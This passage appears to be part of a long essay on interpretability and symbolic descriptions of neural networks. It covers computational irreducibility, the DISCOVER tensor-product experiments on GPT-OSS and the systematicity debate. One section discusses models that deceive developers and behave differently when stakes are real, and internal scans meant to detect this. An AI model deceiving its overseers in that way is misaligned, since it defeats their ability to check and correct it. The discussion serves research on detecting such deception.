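Another argument against fine-grained accounts applies however good the tools become. A system is computationally irreducible if there is no faster way to find out its future state than to let it run. Astronomers can work out where the earth will be in a million years without simulating every day in between, so the earth's orbit is reducible. Ecosystems are often irreducible, which is one reason biologists struggle to predict what an invasive species will do.

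*The limited upside of interpretability*, a 2022 post, applies this to advanced AI in three steps:

- A highly capable AI system interacting with the world will plausibly be irreducible, as ecosystems and brains seem to be.
- The most efficient way to predict its behaviour is then to run it in the same environment, and detailed knowledge of its internals offers no shortcut.
- If the environment is unknown, only coarse models based on sound general principles have a realistic chance of predicting well, and their predictions will be limited in scope.

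The post gives the sex ratio as a rare case in which a coarse model makes an exact prediction. Evolutionary theory implies that most sexually reproducing species should have about as many male as female offspring, whatever the details of their biology.

One commenter pointed out that detailed knowledge can support coarse predictions. Nobody can predict every move of the chess program AlphaZero without running it, but someone who knows roughly how it works can predict that it will win. Whether an AI system is deceiving its developers is a similarly coarse question. Another commenter objected that the argument would apply equally to people, who are at least as complicated as AI systems, yet we predict them fairly well from their goals and habits. A third thought it misleading to divide systems into reducible and irreducible ones, because predictability is a matter of degree. Chemists predict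 new cases much better than ecologists do, and it isn't clear which group interpretability researchers will resemble.

These replies seem right, and the first is the most important for circuits. Irreducibility would rule out predicting every output by a shorter route, but most circuit researchers hope for less than that, and they might still be able to predict that a model will mishandle a certain kind of input. The post's author accepted that researchers might extract such facts from a model's internals, but expected it to be too slow to help in time. Computational irreducibility does little to support that claim, which is about the pace of research.

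### When outward behaviour misleads

Running a model is also a poor test if the model behaves differently when the stakes are real. This is the main argument for looking inside models that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, makes in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. The AI Frontiers article, published a month later, criticises the essay.

Amodei accepts that developers can learn something about deception by talking to a model, but compares this to asking someone whether they are a terrorist. A deceptive model would give a reassuring answer, so a model's good behaviour is weak evidence of what it will do later. Amodei hopes for something like a medical scan that would detect lying, power-seeking and other problems in even very advanced models, and in 2025 expected it to take five to ten years to develop.

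The argument supports white-box methods in general more than it supports circuits. A reliable direction for deception would meet the need as well as a circuit would, and might be much easier to find. Hendrycks and Hiscott make a similar point about the comparison with a scan, since a brain scan shows which regions are active but can't follow a thought from neuron to neuron. With a concept-level method, though, it is hard to know whether the direction is reliable. Researchers usually find it from examples in which they told the model to deceive, and a model that deceives without being told to might represent deception differently. Knowing how the model computes and uses the direction would help them judge its reliability.

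### Can a mechanism explain why a trend breaks?

Deception is an extreme case of a common problem. A behavioural regularity can hold for a long time and then fail without any warning in the earlier outputs. The 28 irregular tasks are milder examples. Lourie, Hu and Cho document these failures and call for a theory of when scaling is predictable, but they don't trace the failures to anything inside the models.

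The evidence that mechanisms can explain such breaks comes mainly from small networks. Wang, Yue and colleagues used circuits to explain why their models never learned to compose isolated facts, and Nanda and colleagues showed that a circuit had been forming gradually before their network suddenly improved at modular addition. Both explanations came after researchers had seen the break.

The exception is ungrokking, in which a network loses its ability to generalise after further training on too few examples. Varma and colleagues predicted this in advance, though from a fairly coarse account of the network's internals. Someone extrapolating from the network's steady accuracy would have expected that accuracy to last.

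## Are symbolic descriptions of today's networks exact or approximate?

Smolensky's claim that symbols describe a connectionist network well but not exactly was hard to test in 1988, because no network of the time could write a paragraph or a computer program. Language models now do both, although they store everything as lists of numbers with no obvious place for a subject or a verb. Smolensky has since returned to the question with three co-authors. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, tried to replace those lists of numbers with the output of a symbolic formula, then checked whether the networks still worked. (Thomas McCoy also led the work on predicting mistakes from the training task, with a different team.)

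### Adding words loses their order

Suppose a network represents each word by two numbers, with "cats" as (2, 1), "chase" as (1, 1) and "dogs" as (1, 3). The simplest way to represent a sentence is to add up the pairs for its words. "Cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" both come to (4, 5), so the sum doesn't show who is chasing whom.

A tensor product representation solves this by binding each word, called a filler, to its position in the sentence, called a role. Roles have their own numbers. Let the subject role be (1, 1) and the object role (1, −1), and leave out the verb, which is the same in both sentences. To bind a filler to a role, multiply each number in the filler by each number in the role:

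- "Cats" as subject gives (2, 2, 1, 1).
- "Dogs" as object gives (1, −1, 3, −3).

These add up to (3, 1, 4, −2). For "dogs chase cats", the same procedure gives (3, −1, 4, 2), so the two sentences now have different codes.

The words are also easy to recover. For the first sentence, averaging the first two numbers and then the last two gives (2, 1), the code for the subject, "cats". Taking half of each pair's difference gives (1, 3), the code for the object, "dogs".

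McCoy and colleagues use a slightly more general version:

*code = W × (sum of filler ⊗ role) + b*

The symbol ⊗ stands for the multiplication above, and *W* and *b* stretch, rotate and shift the result. The final numbers look meaningless to a person, but they still contain the structure in a form a network can easily use.

A network could also keep word order by learning a separate code for every combination, such as "cats-as-subject" and "cats-as-object". That would take an enormous number of codes, and learning one would not help the network learn the others.

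### Replacing a network's code with a formula

McCoy and colleagues call their method DISCOVER. Their first example is a small network that reverses lists of letters, turning Q M Z into Z M Q. One half of the network, the encoder, compresses the list into a single code, and the other half, the decoder, writes the answer from that code. The method has four steps:

1. Choose a hypothesis about the roles, such as each letter's position counted from the left.
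2. Fit numbers for every letter and role, along with *W* and *b*, so that the formula's code for each list is as close as possible to the network's.
3. Give the decoder the formula's code for a new list, in place of the encoder's.
4. Count how often the decoder still writes the whole answer correctly.

This might not have worked, because a network can compute far more complicated functions than the formula can. But with roles that count each letter's position from both ends of the list, the decoder was right at least 99.98% of the time in each of ten networks that reverse lists. Counting only from the right did nearly as well, which makes sense for reversal. Counting only from the left did poorly, and so did giving every letter the same role, which discards the order.

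They repeated the test with four network designs and three tasks. Average accuracy was above 99% in 11 of the 12 combinations and 97.3% in the other. They also tried defining a letter's role by its two neighbours, much as the 1986 past-tense network encoded sounds in threes. This always did worse than counting from both ends, even though it allowed 729 roles instead of 21, so the good results don't come simply from having more numbers to adjust.

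### Sentences stored in a full stop

Language models produce a separate list of activations for every token in every layer, so it is less clear which activations encode a whole sentence. McCoy and colleagues chose those at the full stop, the first place where a model has read the entire sentence. They studied seven models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, and trained a separate decoder to reconstruct each sentence from the activations at its full stop.

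For simple sentences such as "The spy helped the poet", the decoder reconstructed every test sentence perfectly from either the model's code or the formula's. For more complicated sentences, roles based on word order worked much better than roles based on grammar, even when the decoder had to output a grammatical analysis instead of the sentence. The full stops seem to store mostly word order.

These results show that the structure is present, but not that the language model uses it, since the decoder was a new network. McCoy and colleagues therefore turned to GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, and six tasks:

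- arithmetic
- logical syllogisms
- predicting the output of short Python programs
- turning active sentences into passive ones
- changing past-tense sentences to the present
- turning statements into questions

This time they replaced GPT-OSS's activations with the formula's codes in all 25 layers, for every input token that varied between prompts, and let the model produce its answer from them. The best results came from using roles specific to the task, such as "adjective describing the object", and assuming that each token's code also covers the tokens before it. Accuracy stayed close to normal, and the largest drop was 2.36 percentage points, in arithmetic.

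### Moving an adjective inside GPT-OSS

If the formula is right, it should also predict the effects of changing part of a code. McCoy and colleagues started with GPT-OSS's code for "The economists stopped the polite tourists", subtracted the formula's code for "polite" as an adjective describing the object, and added its code for "polite" describing the subject. GPT-OSS should then respond as it would to "The polite economists stopped the tourists".

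| Edit | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Swap two numbers in an arithmetic problem | 97.8% |
| Move a letter from one list to another in a Python program | 95.0% |
| Move an adjective from the object to the subject | 98.0% |
| Move a prepositional phrase from the object to the subject | 89.2% |
| Move a relative clause from the object to the subject | 95.8% |
| Average over all 31 kinds of edit | 90.3% |

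This is a stricter test than ordinary activation patching because the edit comes from the formula instead of another run of the model, so a wrong formula would give a wrong edit.

The edits also helped show where the information is. Replacing one word with another usually worked when the researchers edited only that word's activations. Moving a word to a new role worked much less well unless they also edited the activations of the tokens after it, so information about structure seems to be spread across more tokens than information about word identity.

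Perhaps the edits changed only a word's place in the line. To check, McCoy and colleagues compared two edits that both move "popular" from fifth word to eighth:

- "The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian" becomes "The dancer behind the tutor recognizes the popular librarian".
- "The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian" becomes "The dancer recognizes the tutor behind the popular librarian".

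If GPT-OSS relied only on word order, the edit made for one sentence would also work on the other. For this pair it never did, though the matching edits always worked. For some sentences with relative clauses, however, the mismatched edit worked in 39% of cases in one direction and 61% in the other. The model seems to use grammatical roles but sometimes combines them with word position.

### Words in positions the formula hasn't seen

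None of these results rules out separate codes for "cats-as-subject" and "cats-as-object", because a flexible enough formula can fit each combination separately. So McCoy and colleagues left some combinations out of the data used to fit the formula. For example, the data might include "scientist" as an object but never as a subject. If the network combines words and roles systematically, the formula should still produce the right code for "scientist" as a subject.

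They compared the results with the best score possible without any such system. If a list contains three letters in positions that are new to the formula, the formula could at best place the other letters correctly and put these three in random order, which would be right one time in six. In general, with *n* new combinations of letter and position, the chance is 1/*n*!.

The formula did much better than this for nearly all the networks. On examples with five new combinations, where chance is under 1%, it scored between 86% and 90% for the three language models on which the researchers tuned it. It scored 0% on the same examples without a penalty that discouraged it from using too many dimensions. As a control, the researchers built networks with a random code for each combination. As expected, the formula reproduced the combinations it had seen but failed completely on new ones.

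Arithmetic in GPT-OSS was the main exception. With two new combinations, the formula scored 43% on the examples used for tuning, below the 50% expected by chance. The formula can reproduce the model's arithmetic on familiar combinations, but the test gives no evidence that GPT-OSS binds numbers to positions in the systematic way the formula assumes.

Outside arithmetic, this is some of the best evidence for a law-like regularity in the internals of language models. The formula describes codes that were not used to fit it, and the edits show that it supports claims about what would happen if a word had a different role. But each formula is specific to one model and a narrow set of sentences. Only the general form recurs across models, with fillers multiplied by roles and the products added together.

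### One formula behind several tools

Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, show that this general form also explains why some common interpretability methods work. Take a network that encodes lists of digits. The formula predicts that

*code(2, 1, 7) − code(3, 1, 0) + code(3, 5, 0) = code(2, 5, 7)*

because the difference between the second and third lists is only a 1 changed to a 5 in the middle, and everything else cancels. Analogies of this kind found the right list 99.2% of the time in their small networks. Zhang and McCoy could also compute the change from the formula, without running the network on the second and third lists, and did at least as well. A linear probe that reads out a sentence's subject performs the same operation as recovering "cats" in the example above, and they derive sparse autoencoders and activation patching from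 the formula too.

In the small networks, the formula captured about 94% of the variation in the code, and the decoder gave the right output 99.97% of the time. For three language models, the only reported figure is that the formula captured more than 60% of the variation in the codes for full stops, even though just three parts of the sentences could change. A formula can therefore preserve the behaviour that researchers test while leaving out much of what the network stores.

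### Does the formula predict mistakes?

A formula can reproduce a model's accuracy without reproducing its errors. GPT-OSS gets about 24% of the syllogisms wrong, and almost the same share when it runs on the formula's codes, but they could be different syllogisms. McCoy and colleagues report whether the answers are correct, which doesn't show how well the formula predicts the model's behaviour on a particular problem.

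One of McCoy and colleagues' results suggests that the formula may not predict errors well. For complicated sentences, the decoder did better with the formula's codes than with the model's own, even though it had trained on the model's. In GPT-OSS's middle layer, it reconstructed 96% of these sentences from the formula's codes and 71% from the model's own full stops. McCoy and colleagues argue that the model stores a noisy version of a symbolic structure and that the formula removes the noise. This is plausible, but the formula also has an advantage because it receives the sentence's words and roles directly, while the model may have lost some of them by the time it reaches the full stop. Either way, someone who relied on the formula would expect the decoder to succeed on many sentences where it fails with the model's own codes.

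The formula has other limits:

- **It needs a hypothesis.** The researchers chose the roles by hand, on tasks that a simple program could solve perfectly. Ordinary conversation has no such list of roles.
- **It can include too much.** If a network counts only from the left, a formula that counts from both ends will fit it too. A good fit doesn't show that the network stores everything in the formula.
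- **It isn't a circuit.** It describes the codes, but not how attention heads and MLPs produce or use them.
- **Some networks fit less well.** For ordinary transformers trained to sort letters alphabetically, the best formula kept only 87% of answers correct.

Networks often fail on new combinations, such as "hedgehog" as an object when it appeared only as a subject in training. McCoy and colleagues suggest that a network may develop systematic codes only for combinations in its training data. Their test doesn't contradict this, because they withheld combinations only when fitting the formula, not when training the networks. A symbolic description fitted to familiar sentences could therefore be accurate for those sentences and still wrongly predict that the network will succeed on an unfamiliar one.

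### Where do the symbols belong?

McCoy and colleagues conclude that networks approach symbol systems as a limit but realise them only approximately. This is Smolensky's old position, between the view that networks eliminate symbols and the view that they merely implement them. One reason they give is that the edits fail about 10% of the time. That evidence is ambiguous, because an edit can fail either when the network departs from symbolic structure or when the researchers' formula is wrong. The noisy full stops are better evidence, though they come from a single token and a decoder trained for the purpose.

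*Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, which McCoy wrote with Thomas Griffiths, Brenden Lake and two others in 2025, uses symbols to describe the problem that a mind or network has to solve, at Marr's computational level, and neural networks to describe how the system approximates the solution, at the algorithmic level. It mainly argues that networks now show abilities that once seemed to require symbols inside the head. For example, about 67% of the sentences GPT-2 generated had a grammatical structure that no sentence in its training data shared. Symbols still matter because networks learn these abilities from language, code and mathematics, which are symbolic systems. Rothschild (2025), in *Language and Thought*, similarly holds that language models vindicate subsymbolic architectures while showing how much general reasoning owes to natural language.

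The two positions disagree about prediction more than they first appear to. If symbols describe only the problem, we can use them to specify a good answer, but they are little help in predicting what will happen when someone alters the network's activations. But McCoy and colleagues used symbols to choose such alterations, and 90% of them worked. Griffiths and colleagues had said that reviving symbols at the algorithmic level would take new kinds of evidence, or a better understanding of how networks produce symbolic behaviour. The DISCOVER experiments provide some of that evidence. They support a symbolic description of a network's representations, but don't establish whether its processing follows symbolic rules.

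### A network trained to be systematic

The claim that networks can match human systematicity rests partly on Lake and Baroni's *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023). In their task, some invented words stand for coloured discs and others are instructions, such as "repeat the previous colour three times". After seeing 14 examples, people or networks have to work out the meaning of longer phrases, including phrases that apply an instruction to a colour word they have seen only by itself.

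Lake and Baroni trained an ordinary transformer on a long series of such puzzles, with new meanings for the words each time. The network receives the examples and the question as one input, and its weights don't change during the test. This is a form of meta-learning, in which a system learns how to learn a kind of task.

Twenty-five people gave the exact answer 80.7% of the time. The best network was right on every question when it gave its most probable answer, and 82.4% of the time when the researchers sampled from its answers. The network and people also did poorly on some of the same questions, and their scores across ten questions had a correlation of 0.79. Lake and Baroni said they had met Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge. Smolensky, quoted in *Explainability Through Systematicity* (2025), called the method a "breakthrough in the ability to train networks to be systematic".

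### Small changes that break it

Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, tested the version of the network that Lake and Baroni had trained only on strictly correct answers. They kept the same examples, generated 100 new phrases and tried each phrase with every assignment of words to colours. The network was right under every assignment for 51 phrases, under only some assignments for 24 and under none for 25.

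One failure involves a phrase that combines three instructions. "Surround" puts one colour on both sides of another, "after" swaps the order of two parts, and "thrice" repeats a colour three times. In English, the phrase would be "red surround green after green thrice", and the right answer is green, green, green, red, green, red. The network gave this answer in only 46% of cases, or 64% when the examples came in random order. Accepting another way of grouping the words raises these figures to 70% and 86%.

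The network had answered the same phrase correctly when all three colours were green. But every grouping of the words then gives six green discs, so that success couldn't show that the network grouped them correctly.

Its accuracy also depended on which colour it had seen only in isolation, though this should make no difference. With the examples in a fixed order, it was right 62% of the time when that colour was green and 16% when it was yellow.

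The network fails most clearly at repetition. During training, each instruction produced between two and eight discs. The network could learn a new word for "repeat five times" but not for "repeat once" or "repeat nine times". It failed outside the training range even when the examples contained the answer and it only had to copy it. When Goodale and Mascarenhas trained a new network without any instructions of length four, it couldn't reliably handle that length, although it had trained on lengths three and five.

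These failures could be found without looking inside the network. Accuracy fell with length much as the frequency of each length in training did, so someone who knew the training data could have predicted the pattern. Describing the network as "systematic" would have led to the wrong prediction, even though it seemed a fair summary of the published results. A useful next experiment would be to fit a DISCOVER formula to this network and see whether the fit is worse on the phrases the network gets wrong.

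Goodale and Mascarenhas didn't give the new questions to people. They are probably right that people could learn "repeat nine times", but people might also struggle with some of the 49 phrases on which the network did poorly. The failures were also found in only one small model. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* reports human-like generalisation to new combinations in another meta-trained network, and finds the same ability in language models trained on large amounts of text. GPT-4 got only 58% on Lake and Baroni's task, but that model is more than three years old.

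### Is behaving systematically enough?

Goodale and Mascarenhas have a second objection, which would apply even to a network that never made a mistake. They imagine a group of minds whose language has exactly four sentences, *aRa*, *aRb*, *bRa* and *bRb*. A mind could store these as a list and use all of them correctly. But the list doesn't explain why every mind in the group has all four sentences, when a mind could just as easily store three. An analysis into two terms and a relation does explain it, because a mind that can combine the parts one way can combine them the other ways too. Goodale and Mascarenhas think Fodor and Pylyshyn were asking for this kind of explanation, which no test score can provide. *Explainability Through Systematicity* also treats Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge as both a theoretical argument and a prediction that networks will struggle.

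They admit that someone could design a symbolic system with a special rule forbidding one of the four sentences, but they argue that this would take extra work, while systematicity comes by default. The argument is reasonable, but training could also explain systematicity in networks. If the training text contains all four kinds of sentence, we can expect every network trained on it to learn all four, whether it uses a list or a rule. The two explanations make different predictions when the text contains only three. The network that couldn't fill in the missing length of four behaved as the training explanation predicts.

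The DISCOVER results, published two months later, partly answer this objection. Goodale and Mascarenhas accept that tensor products can give a network something like the parts of a sentence, but say that connectionist explanations of systematicity have always needed strong constraints on the network's design. McCoy and colleagues found such parts in networks with no special design. But they haven't explained why training produces them, so they can't yet predict which networks will have them or for which combinations of words.

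### How far does the old debate carry over?

Smolensky's principle from the older debate is that lower levels matter for prediction only when the higher-level description isn't exact. Symbolic descriptions of today's networks are approximate so far, so a circuit-level account could predict the exceptions. McCoy and colleagues leave to future work whether these exceptions are noise or help networks combine strict rules with the looser patterns of ordinary language.

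The comparison breaks down if we treat "symbolic" as another word for behaviour and "subsymbolic" as another word for circuits. Smolensky was comparing two theories of how people think, and both were about what happens inside the mind. Linguists who said that speakers use a rule for "-ed" meant that the rule was in the speaker's head. A behaviour-level account makes no such claim. The distinction between symbols and numerical quantities cuts across the distinction between outputs and internals:

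| | Describes outputs only | Describes internal components |
|---|---|---|
| Symbols and rules | "Output the name that isn't repeated" | The heads in GPT-2 small that find the repeated name and copy the other one |
| Numerical quantities | A scaling law for loss | The rotations that small networks use for modular addition |

The circuit in GPT-2 small is therefore a lower-level account than the rule about names, but most of its description is still symbolic. Evidence that symbolic descriptions of a network are only approximate doesn't show that a circuit-level account will be more accurate, because the usual description of a circuit may be approximate for the same reason.

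Another difference is that anyone who has a model knows all its weights and so has an exact numerical description of it, while Smolensky could only hope that a subsymbolic theory would fit the brain. The open question for a network like GPT-OSS is how well a much shorter description can predict its behavior.

With the weights, researchers can also run experiments that were impossible in the 1980s, such as replacing every code in a network with the one a formula predicts, or moving an adjective between roles. Nobody can do this to a person, so the results don't settle the debate among Fodor, Pylyshyn and Smolensky. McCoy and colleagues suggest fitting their formula to recordings of brain activity, but they don't claim that brains use tensor products.
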